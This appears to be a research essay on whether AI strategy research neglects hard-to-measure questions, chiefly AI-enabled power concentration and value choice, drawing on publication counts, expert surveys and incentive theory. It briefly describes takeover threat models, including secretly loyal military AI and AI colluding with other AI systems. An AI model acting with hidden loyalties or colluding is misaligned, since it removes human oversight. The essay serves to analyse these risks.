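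| Development papers in the top five journals | 2000 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 0 | 10 |
| Other papers | 21 | 22 |
| Total | 21 | 32 |

Trials accounted for nearly all the growth, but the number of other papers did not fall. In a wider set of 14 journals, McKenzie found that only 44 of 454 development papers in 2015 were trials. He also checked whether younger economists ran only trials. Among 53 junior members of a leading research network, the median share of trials in their published work was 13 per cent, and it was 30 per cent among those who had published at least one.

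In a later count, *What does the development economics literature study the most?*, Leight used AI tools to sort 1,600 development papers by topic and method. The papers were published between 2021 and 2025 in leading general journals and the Journal of Development Economics, and a quarter were trials. The most common topic was firms, followed by labour, political economy, behavioural economics, and trade and macroeconomics. Trials did not make up a clear majority in any topic. *Replications in Development Economics* reports that the number of theoretical papers in its sample stayed roughly constant as the number of trials grew.

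These figures are hard to reconcile with Moss's claim in *More evidence won't save development* that trials have "pretty much overtaken the entire field", but they don't rule out a milder version of it. The top journals published 11 more development papers in 2015 than in 2000, and 10 of the extra papers were trials. The counts don't show whether, without trials, the journals would have given some of that space to work on growth or institutions, or published fewer development papers.

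Leight's topics also have no equivalent from before the boom in trials, so they can't show whether research on growth has declined. Her sample leaves out the specialist journals in macroeconomics and trade, where much of that research may appear. And "political economy" is a broad label that could cover both a trial of whether leaflets change how people vote and a study of why some states stay corrupt for centuries.

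A large question can also fall out of favour for reasons unrelated to data. In *The development economics I'd like to see*, Hanney criticises economists for neglecting industrial policy (government support for particular industries) even though it is central to most countries' growth strategies. He attributes the neglect to a mix of ideology, methods and incentives. Economists still consider the large questions important, however. In *Program Report*, Jayachandran and Olken (2026) give first place to the question of why some countries are poor and others wealthy.

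### Rewards for precision

Akerlof (2020) makes a more general version of Hanney's point about incentives. In *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics*, he argues that economics rewards "hard" work and penalises "soft" work, so economists ignore important topics that they can't approach in a hard way. By "hard" he roughly means precise, not difficult. He proposes that the profession re-examine how it decides on publication and promotion, and tolerate a much wider range of methods.

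To see how the bias could work, suppose a journal scores papers out of ten for importance and for precision. One paper gets 9 for importance and 3 for precision, while another gets 4 and 8. If both qualities count equally, the papers tie on 12. If precision counts double, the more important paper loses by 15 to 20. A young economist who needs publications to keep her job would learn to choose the second kind of project, even if she thought the first kind mattered more.

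Akerlof argues from incentives that the bias exists, but he does not measure how much important research it has prevented. Measuring this would be difficult because unwritten papers leave no record.

Leight's count offers a weak test of whether top journals avoid large subjects. Trade and macroeconomics make up 15 per cent of development papers in the top five journals, against 7 per cent in the specialist Journal of Development Economics, so the top journals don't seem to simply avoid such subjects. This doesn't refute Akerlof, because a mathematical model of growth can be very precise. It suggests that precision and data are separate advantages, and that a large question may do well in a field that prizes precision if somebody can state it formally. A historian's account of how a democracy collapsed might be less welcome there, however good the evidence for it.

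### AI tools and the range of science

The broadest evidence of narrowing comes from the natural sciences. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI as a research tool, and it flagged about 311,000, or 0.75 per cent. Its labels largely matched those that experts gave a sample by hand.

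Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. The advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, although differences in ambition or technical skill could still explain part of it.

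To measure the range of topics, the team used another language model to convert each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. Papers on similar subjects get similar numbers, so the lists work like map coordinates, with related papers close together. The team then took a random sample of 1,000 papers, found its centre by averaging their coordinates, and calculated what they called its knowledge extent:

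knowledge extent = distance from the centre of the sample to the paper furthest from it

They did this 1,000 times for AI papers and 1,000 times for other papers in each field. Equal sample sizes matter because a larger sample would tend to contain more unusual papers. The median extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over two hundred subfields.

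A single unusual paper can greatly change this measure. If three papers lie at positions 1, 2 and 9 on a line, their centre is 4 and their extent is 5. Moving the last paper to 6 shifts the centre to 3 and cuts the extent to 3. Hao and colleagues therefore also measured how evenly papers were spread across the map, and found that AI papers were more bunched together.

A topic's popularity, the earlier impact of its papers and its priority for funders had almost no relation to how much AI work it attracted, but the availability of data seemed to matter a great deal. Part of this is a technical necessity, because scientists who use machine learning have to work where there is data for it to learn from. The finding therefore supports the streetlight worry less strongly than it appears to. Researchers who can manage with interviews, history or argument are freer to study topics where data is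 scarce.

The study compares papers that used AI with papers that did not, so it does not show that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers were a tiny fraction of the total, and they would narrow science only if they replaced more varied work. The study does not show what the same scientists would have written without AI. Its evidence on follow-up research is mixed. Papers citing a given AI paper covered a range of topics about 3 per cent wider than papers citing a given non-AI paper, but they cited one another 22 per cent less often, which suggests that many researchers were working on the same popular problems without building on each other's work.

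Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish whether AI caused the differences in impact, and the same caution applies to the range of topics. Scientists already working on crowded problems with plenty of data may have been the most likely to adopt AI, in which case their narrow focus came before their use of AI. The period they studied also mostly covers older machine-learning methods, so their evidence on recent language models is preliminary.

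### Cheaper satellite images

The best evidence that data can *widen* research comes from Landsat, NASA's programme for photographing the Earth from space. The US government handed the programme to a private company in 1985. For the next decade, an image cost $4,400 and scientists were not allowed to share it. In 1995, the government took the programme back, lowered the price to $2,500 and let scientists pass images on for free. A typical study, comparing three places at two dates, needed six images, which now cost $15,000 instead of $26,400, or less if a colleague already had some of them.

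Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, followed about 24,000 Landsat papers by over 34,000 authors. Clouds and technical faults had left some parts of the Earth with far fewer good images than others, and cheaper access should have mattered more where there were many images to buy. To separate the effect of access from the general growth of science, the team divided the land into blocks about 115 miles across and compared well-covered blocks with poorly covered ones before and after 1995. The number of papers on well-covered blocks roughly tripled relative to the others, and the number of highly cited papers rose about sixfold. The team also checked that neither newly taken images nor the rapid growth of Chinese science explained the increase.

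More of the growth came from authors in poorer countries and at lower-ranked universities. Nagaraj and colleagues then compared papers by newcomers with papers that had at least one author who had used Landsat before 1995. Newcomers introduced 3,982 new study locations, against 1,965 for the earlier users. Newcomers wrote more papers, but each was still 15 per cent more likely to introduce a new location. Their abstracts also contained more words new to Landsat papers, about 2.5 per paper against 1.7. These words were often related, which suggests new subjects and not just new vocabulary. One group concerned a freshwater snail that spreads disease in China, a topic that Western scientists might well have overlooked.

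The evidence for this widening is weaker than the evidence for the rise in output. Nagaraj and colleagues describe their diversity estimates as descriptive, not causal, and any literature that grows quickly will tend to cover more places and use more words. Their strongest result is that research grew most where images were already plentiful. Researchers shifted their attention towards places with more data, even as the group using the data became more varied.

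The team also measured diversity only among Landsat papers. Satellite images are useful for studying forests, cities, farms and snails, but not for studying how a ministry makes decisions. If cheap images drew some geographers away from questions like that, the study would not have detected the shift.

A second case shows what happens when new data covers subjects that had none. In July 2021, scientists gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, an AI system. Before that, determining a single structure could take a great deal of laboratory time. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins that already had one. They have not yet found a similar shift in early drug development. Laboratories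 also kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before.

### Conditions for narrowing and widening

AlphaFold's predicted structures were most useful for proteins that scientists had known little about, while AI tools in science worked best in areas that already had plenty of data. In this respect, AI strategy looks more like the second case. Another million logged conversations would add detail to the study of AI usage but reveal little about how a small group might take over a state.

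Access also matters, because the Landsat newcomers brought questions of their own. Data on AI strategy is partly open. A student in Kenya or Brazil might use the free AGORA collection of AI policy documents to ask something that researchers in Washington have not considered, although she would find less in it on her own country. But outside researchers can't search the private conversations behind Anthropic's usage reports, so they depend on what the company chooses to count and publish.

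In development economics, the number of papers without trials held steady as the number with trials grew, partly because journals published more development papers overall. AI strategy may be going through a similar expansion. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the Center for Global Development think tank, reports that AI trials are on track to make up one in five of the trials economists register, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. Over half of the AI trials concern behaviour, education or labour. Most of the economists running them would probably otherwise have run trials on something else, so their move into AI need not take anyone away from work on power concentration or the long-run trajectory. But only a few dozen people do macrostrategy, and if ten of them moved to measurable projects, the loss would be serious even if AI research as a whole grew more varied.

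Whether they move will depend partly on money and careers, and these favour narrowing. The CGD note reports that Anthropic has committed $200 million to large trials, though not all of them will concern AI. A fund tied to one method can support only the questions that suit that method. CGD warns that economists will need macroeconomic work to understand AI's effects on whole economies. It calculates that the average AI trial is planned to last 11.3 months, long enough for companies to release more than three new generations of models. Some of the precise answers will therefore be out of date when they arrive, which weakens the case for preferring them.

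These conditions make the Landsat pattern the most likely one for AI strategy. More people will probably study more countries and more uses of AI, but mostly within the subjects the data covers. That would widen the field, but its most neglected questions would get no more attention, and they would get less only if money or researchers moved away from them.

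## Which questions get attention in AI strategy research?

The evidence on which questions get attention comes from counts of policy documents, technical papers and people, and from the risks that international panels chose to give a chapter in their reports. These sources overlap with AI strategy research, but none of them is a direct count of it. Most of the evidence suggests that power concentration gets little dedicated attention. It shows almost nothing about how much attention value choice gets, mainly because nobody made it a category.

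### Policy documents

The largest count covers policy. In a pilot with CSET, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2025) used a language model to rate how well more than 950 documents from AGORA, the collection of AI laws and standards, covered each item in a standard list of AI risks. The list now has 24 categories, which condense most of the 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks. In April 2026 the team extended the work to over 1,000 documents (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

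In the update, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that documents most often covered security flaws in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. They least often covered AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, power centralisation and environmental harm. Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact, for example by colluding. Devaluation of human effort means people's skills and creative work lose value because AI can produce so much. CSET reported that AI welfare, multi-agent risks and devaluation were also the least-covered topics in the pilot.

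A ranking shows which risks come last but not by how much. Power centralisation could be covered in half as many documents as a risk in the middle of the list, or a tenth as many.

There is also little evidence on how accurately the model rates documents. For the pilot, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. If one document in twenty covers a risk, a random set of six has only a 26 per cent chance of including one that does, so the comparison barely tested the model on rare risks. The newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven reports that the update replaced the pilot's five-point scale with a simpler one (no, minimal or good coverage) and changed the instructions to make the model less overconfident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative is still working on a systematic validation study.

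The model has a known tendency to record coverage that isn't there when a document uses the language of governance. Nearly every policy document uses such language, so the high rank of "governance failure" is doubtful. On an earlier version of its website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative warned that the model misapplied this category and told readers not to rely on the result.

False positives distort the counts for rare risks most. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 documents cover privacy and 30 cover power centralisation, and that for each risk, the model wrongly flags 3 per cent of the documents that don't cover it. This would add 15 documents to the privacy count, a 3 per cent increase, but about 29 to the power centralisation count, nearly doubling it. False positives at the same rate for every risk would therefore make power centralisation look better covered than it is, so they can't explain its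 low rank.

The collection's tilt towards US federal proposals is a bigger limitation. The ranking mostly reflects the priorities of people who draft American policy, and it gives a bill that never passes the same weight as a major law. In the pilot, the most covered sectors were public administration, scientific research and national security. Many of the documents may therefore concern the government's own use of AI, where security and reliability are obvious concerns.

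The category of power centralisation covers any AI-driven concentration of power or resources, including an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. It ranks near the bottom even though a bill to share the profits of automation could count. But a limit on AI surveillance by the police might fall under a separate category for surveillance and influence. AGORA also leaves out laws that restrain power without addressing AI, such as constitutions and most competition statutes, so low coverage in AI documents doesn't mean that few laws restrain power.

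*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the EA Forum, gives another set of scores, using different categories, and its results are somewhat different. Alignment and control had the highest average score for policy coverage, 1.04, and economic and systemic risks had the lowest, 0.30. Long-term and existential risks scored 0.67, above operational and infrastructure risks at 0.48. These are one post's own ratings, but they are a reason not to assume that policy neglects a risk just because it is remote.

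### Research papers

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "governance", and used an OpenAI model to remove false matches. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, about one in eight.

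The model then sorted these papers into eight categories, using only their titles and abstracts. The companies increasingly focused on alignment (making models behave as intended) and on testing and evaluation. They gave little priority to policy and governance or to the effects of models after release. Universities had come to do most of the research on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues also searched the whole collection for eight topics that become pressing once people use AI products. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

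| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 |
| Behaviour, including persuasion and flattery | 16 | 6 |
| Commercial uses, including advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together, these topics account for about 6 per cent of the universities' papers and 4 per cent of the companies'. The 4 per cent is the share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which are not about safety, that contain certain words in the title or abstract. It does not measure how much company research examines AI systems in use, because the word search could count a paper about a hospital chatbot that was never used outside the laboratory and might miss one about emotional dependence on a popular chatbot. A rough check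 of the papers on testing and evaluation provides more direct evidence, finding that only 15 to 35 per cent dealt substantively with systems after release.

The companies wrote 30 per cent of the papers but received 60 per cent of the citations, so their choices have more influence than their number of papers suggests. But a single paper can change the citation figures a lot. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seems to omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three-quarters.

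These figures are weak evidence of how strategy researchers divide their time. The sample includes no think tanks, and it leaves out most papers that don't mention language models or similar terms in the title or abstract. None of the eight categories is about power, so a paper on who will control advanced AI would probably fall under policy and governance, along with papers on technical standards. The results do show that a subject can be neglected even when there is plenty of data on it. Companies, for example, have detailed records of how people use their products but publish little about the resulting harms.

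### People and money

Headcount estimates cover topics closer to strategy research. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and that the number is in the tens for many other AI risks. For one of those risks, 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* estimates that a few dozen people at a handful of organisations are trying to prevent AI from putting extreme power in the hands of a small group, and that even fewer do so full time. The estimate for AI macrostrategy is also in the dozens, and some people probably belong to both groups.

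These are informal estimates from an organisation that encourages people to enter neglected fields, but the gap would remain large even if they were far off. If only 500 people worked on alignment and control and as many as 100 on extreme power concentration, the ratio would still be five to one.

A more useful test for streetlight bias would compare the few dozen people working on power with those who study AI usage, compute or legislation. Alignment and control are the wrong comparison because much of that work is technical, not strategic. The people studying usage, compute or legislation would be difficult to count because they include economists and lawyers who spend only part of their time on AI.

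Even less is known about funding. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of one public round of grants on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million. Anthropic has committed 50 times as much to large trials. More private money was available for work on power concentration, and a single new funder could greatly change the total in a field this small.

The institutions that do macrostrategy have also changed. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, two Oxford centres that did much of the earlier work, have shut down. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, has set up Forethought in Oxford. The think tank Rethink Priorities has started an AI strategy team, which had not yet published anything when 80,000 Hours listed it.

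That list names eleven organisations where someone might do macrostrategy research, but several of them focus on other work. For example, Redwood Research mainly works on aligning and controlling AI systems, while Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving make grants. The closures don't show that the field has shrunk, since researchers can move to new organisations.

### Where to draw the boundary

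The 80,000 Hours estimate of a few dozen people includes only those who work on *extreme* power concentration driven by AI. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that many people in government, the legal system, universities and civil society work on power concentration in general.

A slightly wider definition would include the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York that has long studied the power of large technology companies over AI. A much wider one would include a good part of political science, since political scientists study how leaders gain and keep power and what restrains them. By that definition, thousands of people work on the subject.

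The right boundary depends on how much of the older research would still apply. Some of it clearly would, and 80,000 Hours itself uses the history of coups to judge how easily a small group could seize a state. Mature democracies almost never have coups, but small forces have sometimes succeeded by persuading other troops not to intervene.

Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people. But 80,000 Hours worries that military AI systems could be trained to obey one official, or made secretly loyal to a company's leaders, so that nobody would have to persuade any troops. Strikes and uprisings would also lose their force if machines did most of the work and the fighting. Political scientists only have evidence about rulers who needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers.

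Research on corporate power is easier to apply to AI than research on coups. 80,000 Hours describes an economic route to extreme concentration of power, in which AI companies pay most of a government's revenue and the government comes to serve them instead of its voters. Companies already lobby governments and control resources that others need, so researchers can study early forms of this directly. Counting only the few dozen specialists therefore exaggerates the neglect of corporate influence more than that of AI-enabled coups.

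How much attention value choice gets depends even more on how widely the question is defined. Philosophers have argued for over two thousand years about which values should guide a society, so on a wide definition it is one of the most studied questions. A narrow definition covers only which values should guide advanced AI and who should decide, and the counts include no figure for how many people study that. Strauss and colleagues' alignment category covers work on making AI systems act in line with human values, which mostly takes those values as given. The list of 24 risks has a category for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human values, but none for choosing among the values people hold.

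### International reports

International reports on AI also indicate priorities, because their writers have to choose a few subjects from many. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with guidance from more than 100 experts. Of its eight chapters on particular risks, four cover malicious uses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and two cover malfunctions, including loss of control. The other two cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, which the report calls systemic risks.

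The report has no chapter on concentrated power, although the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists it in a foreword among the challenges the report reviews. The writing group included two people from Forethought, which studies AI-enabled autocracy, so the omission is unlikely to be an oversight.

Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope of the new edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. These include some of the best-documented harms from AI, so the new edition did not simply drop whatever was hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues intended it to complement a United Nations panel's work on broader concerns.

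That panel has since published its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the 40-member panel. In the summary, the panel warns that the concentration of AI capabilities in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture" and weaken democratic accountability. Someone who looked only at the chapters of the *International AI Safety Report* might conclude that international experts had overlooked the subject.

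The concentration figures in the United Nations panel's summary are measurable proxies, much like market shares. The United States has an estimated 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

### How experts rank the same risks

Low coverage is a problem only if the neglected subjects are important. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the same 24 risks that the MIT team looked for in policy documents. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

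For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures against the risks.

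Power centralisation came fourth for severity, with an average of 3.47 out of 5. Dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems), and weapons and cyberattacks tied for first at 3.49. On average, the experts gave power centralisation an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nothing changes, and 11 per cent with pragmatic measures. Only five risks stayed above 10 per cent with those measures.

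The table compares these results with the risks that policy documents cover most and least. It also shows how many of the 272 experts said they had relevant knowledge of each risk.

| Risk | Coverage in policy documents | Experts with relevant knowledge | Among the five most severe? | Above 10% chance of catastrophe despite measures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | High | 103 | No | No |
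| Governance failure | High, but unreliable | 155 | No | No |
| Unreliable performance | High | 127 | No | No |
| Loss of privacy | High | 106 | No | No |
| Lack of transparency | High | 163 | No | No |
| Environmental harm | Low | 34 | No | Yes |
| Power centralisation | Low | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Devaluation of human effort | Low | 51 | No | No |
| Multi-agent risks | Low | 109 | No | No |
| AI welfare | Low | 48 | Not comparable | Not comparable |

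None of the five risks that documents cover most is among the five that experts consider most severe. Power centralisation is the clearest mismatch because it alone ranks in the bottom five for coverage and the top five for severity. Low coverage may be more reasonable for the devaluation of human effort and for multi-agent risks. AI welfare received low ratings, but Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that experts think it unimportant. Their scale measured harm to people and institutions, and the experts struggled to apply it to AI systems.

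Risks with more coverage in policy documents generally have more experts. Every well-covered risk has more than 100, while most of the others have far fewer. Multi-agent risks are the exception, with slightly more experts than loss of privacy, so researchers seem to have taken up a subject that lawmakers haven't. The 80 experts on power centralisation outnumber the few dozen people that 80,000 Hours counts, partly because the category includes economic inequality and partly because people can be experts on a risk without working to prevent it.

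These severity ratings came only from people who claimed knowledge of the risk, and specialists may overrate the dangers of their own subject. But all 272 experts, whatever their field, also chose up to three risks that most concerned them. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8 per cent chose, followed by power centralisation, which 23.5 per cent chose. Concern about power centralisation therefore extends beyond specialists, although more than three-quarters of the experts did not choose it.

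There are other reasons to treat the ranking cautiously. The 95 per cent interval for the 18 per cent estimate runs from about 12 to 25 per cent, and the experts disagreed more about power centralisation than about risks with a historical record, such as cybercrime. Some of the experts volunteered for the survey, and people who were already worried may have been more likely to do so. In earlier long-range forecasting exercises, specialists often gave much higher odds of extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters did.

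The scale might also have made power centralisation look less serious than it is. It put a permanent authoritarian regime at the same level as a million deaths, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such a regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. The five-year horizon excludes most of what makes the long-run trajectory important.

TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* argues that policymakers respond mainly to risks that fit existing security frameworks, and treat concentration of power with far less urgency. Its main example is a US executive order on voluntary early government access to advanced models, issued after reports that an Anthropic model could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. One order is weak evidence of a general pattern, but it is consistent with how often policy documents cover security.

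Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk is, so their ranking can't establish where another researcher would do the most good. The two scenarios give a rough hint: the experts seem to think power centralisation is harder to reduce than competitive dynamics, but can still be reduced substantially. They expected pragmatic measures to cut the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation by more than a third, from 18 to 11 per cent, and from competitive dynamics by more than half, from about 17 to 7 per cent.

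## Is measurability the reason some questions get less attention?

Experts rank power centralisation among the most severe AI risks, yet few policy documents cover it. Streetlight bias would produce that mismatch, but so would a shortage of jobs or a reluctance to offend powerful people. To attribute it to measurability, we need to explain how a lack of data reduces attention, and we need some evidence that questions with more data get more attention.

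### Governments ask for evidence

Strategy researchers want to influence policymakers. If policymakers listen only to claims backed by data, researchers have a reason to choose questions they can answer with data.

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at future dangers from AI, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". A writer for Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noticed a sudden rise in such calls during the debate over the bill, and took them to imply that policymakers should leave catastrophic risks alone until researchers know more about them.

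In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that "highly committal" policy should rest on evidence that meets a high standard, because a major law may do more harm than good if legislators don't understand the risk. They also wanted research on many kinds of risk, including extreme ones, and an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of real harm. They proposed a blueprint that matches possible events, such as a model gaining a particular ability, to policy responses. People who disagree about how likely an event is could still agree on what to do if it happens.

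*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, is partly a reply to that statement. They argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the risks, since some harms are much easier to detect than others. For example, developers can train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but it may still associate the group with different ideas in ways that are harder to spot. Other harms are not preceded by smaller ones. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings. An AI-enabled coup might likewise happen without smaller coups to study beforehand.

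The two sides disagree partly about how much to trust rough estimates of probability. Suppose two laws each cost 1 unit. The first would prevent a harm of 4 units that has a 95 per cent chance of occurring, so its expected benefit is 3.8. The second would prevent a harm of 200 units that has a 5 per cent chance, so its expected benefit is 10. A government that acts only when it is 90 per cent confident a harm will occur will pass the first law and reject the second, even though the second has the higher expected benefit.

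But if the true chance is 0.1 per cent, the second law has an expected benefit of only 0.2 and costs more than it saves. Arvind Narayanan, one of the 17 researchers, and Sayash Kapoor have argued that such estimates are not meaningful because there is no past data to calibrate them. That is a good reason to distrust the 5 per cent estimate, but it doesn't show that the government should do nothing. Doing nothing is the better choice only if the chance is below 0.5 per cent.

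Casper and colleagues also accuse the other side of helping industry to delay regulation. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to cause such delays. The statement by the 17 researchers did not disclose that five of them had ties to for-profit companies. Those ties are a reason to examine the statement closely, but they don't refute it.

The two positions are closer than this accusation suggests. Bommasani and colleagues demand strong evidence only for highly committal policy, and they support rules that would make developers more transparent. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can justify delaying limits on what developers may do with their systems, but they object to delaying rules that would make companies reveal information, because such rules help produce the missing evidence.

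Neither side measured whether the demand for evidence changes what researchers study, but statements by British ministers suggest how it might. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government announcement, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan praised a set of test results for putting "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of thinking about AI. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech to a defence think tank, Kendall warned that control of AI was becoming more concentrated, citing five companies' control of 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from around 60 per cent a year earlier. A researcher who wanted to be quoted in such a speech would have more reason to measure compute than to analyse how an official might use AI to escape oversight.

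### Leaders act on problems they can see

A legible problem is one that decision-makers can easily understand and will notice if it is unsolved. Wei Dai argued in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that work on legible problems can have little value or even do harm. Company leaders and governments are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while they can see that it has a serious unsolved problem. Solving that problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the problems they can't see.

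Suppose researchers need three years to solve a legible problem and five years to solve an obscure one. A company that sees only the legible problem will release its system after three years, when the obscure problem still needs two more. If extra researchers help solve the legible problem in two years, the company will release a year earlier, when the obscure problem still needs three more. If they instead persuade the company that the obscure problem is serious, it will wait the full five years. Wei Dai concluded that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

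Wei Dai added that problems which leaders can't see are probably also hard for researchers and funders to see, so few people work on them. This would explain some neglect, but legibility is not the same as measurability. In the discussion below the essay, one commenter listed four reasons why a problem might be obscure:

- It will affect future systems but doesn't affect today's.
- It takes a long chain of reasoning to understand.
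- People hold a mistaken assumption about existing systems.
- It is emotionally or politically inconvenient.

Only the first is mainly a lack of data, and better data might not help much with the last. Leaders can also see a problem clearly because they care about it, even if no one has measured it well. When commenters asked for an example of a legible problem, Wei Dai suggested "wokeness" at xAI, the company that develops the Grok chatbot.

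Several commenters doubted that leaders would delay a release over a problem they could see. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after Grok's "MechaHitler" incident. If the company in the example would release its system after two years regardless, extra work on the legible problem would only help, because the system would have one unsolved problem instead of two. Wei Dai replied that the argument still applies to whichever problems do hold up a release.

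Those problems may be few. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports a November 2026 letter in which the directors of the AI Security Institute, a British government body, told the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. This problem could hardly be more legible, yet companies have continued to release new models.

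Another objection was that problems become easier to solve as they become more legible. A commenter argued that the best time to work on a danger may be just before AI becomes capable of causing it, when researchers can demonstrate it in experiments. Wei Dai also discussed alignment researcher Paul Christiano's counterargument that solving a legible problem may build the knowledge and skills needed for a more obscure one. For strategy researchers, studying how officials use AI today could be a first step towards working out how they might abuse it later, though it would help little if the researchers never went on to study the abuse.

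Another objection was that legibility might be a fairly good guide to importance. In that case, following Wei Dai's advice would move scarce talent from urgent problems to fruitless ones. The advice influenced at least one reader, who reported caring slightly less about protecting against AI-related chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

### Rewards for output that funders can measure

Even researchers who understand an obscure problem may avoid it if their employers reward something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when a worker has several tasks and her employer can measure only some of them. In the two-task case, she receives

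pay = fixed salary + *a* × measured output on task 1 + *b* × measured output on task 2

In the simplest version, an hour of work on either task adds one unit of output and takes the same effort. An hour therefore earns her *a* on the first task and *b* on the second. If *a* is even slightly larger than *b*, she will spend all her time on the first task. An employer who needs both tasks done must set *a* equal to *b*.

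This becomes expensive when the second task is hard to measure. Her pay then depends partly on luck, and she will want compensation for the risk. Its cost for the second task is

½ × her aversion to risk × *b*² × variance of the measurement error

The variance describes how much the measurements typically differ from what the worker actually produced. If the employer has no useful measure of the second task, the variance is effectively infinite and the only workable value of *b* is zero. Then *a* must be zero too, so the best contract is a fixed salary, even if the employer can measure the first task perfectly. The worker will still do some work, because most people will do a certain amount before more becomes a burden.

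A hypothetical researcher on a fixed salary is willing to work 40 hours a week. Her funder wants her to study both AI usage and power concentration, and values her week at the square root of the product of the hours she spends on each. If she divides her time equally, as the funder asks, her week is worth √(20 × 20) = 20. If the funder then offers a bonus for each finding about usage, and she responds by working 50 hours, all on usage, the funder pays for more work but her week is worth √(50 × 0) = 0.

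Holmstrom and Milgrom's example was paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on the basic skills in the tests. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2018) added the example of Wells Fargo, an American bank that measured its branch managers' sales performance daily. Some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it had to pay $185 million in penalties and badly damaged its reputation.

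The theory fits AI strategy research only under certain conditions. Research funders rarely pay per finding, but future grants and jobs can act as a bonus. A funder who counts publications rewards an essay on power as much as a report on AI usage, so this favours research on usage only if it is quicker to write up or easier to publish. The bias would be stronger if funders looked for results they could check. If the theory is right, researchers with secure salaries should also be more willing to study power and values than those who depend on short grants. If the two groups choose the same topics, rewards are probably not the main cause of the neglect.

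### Other reasons for neglect

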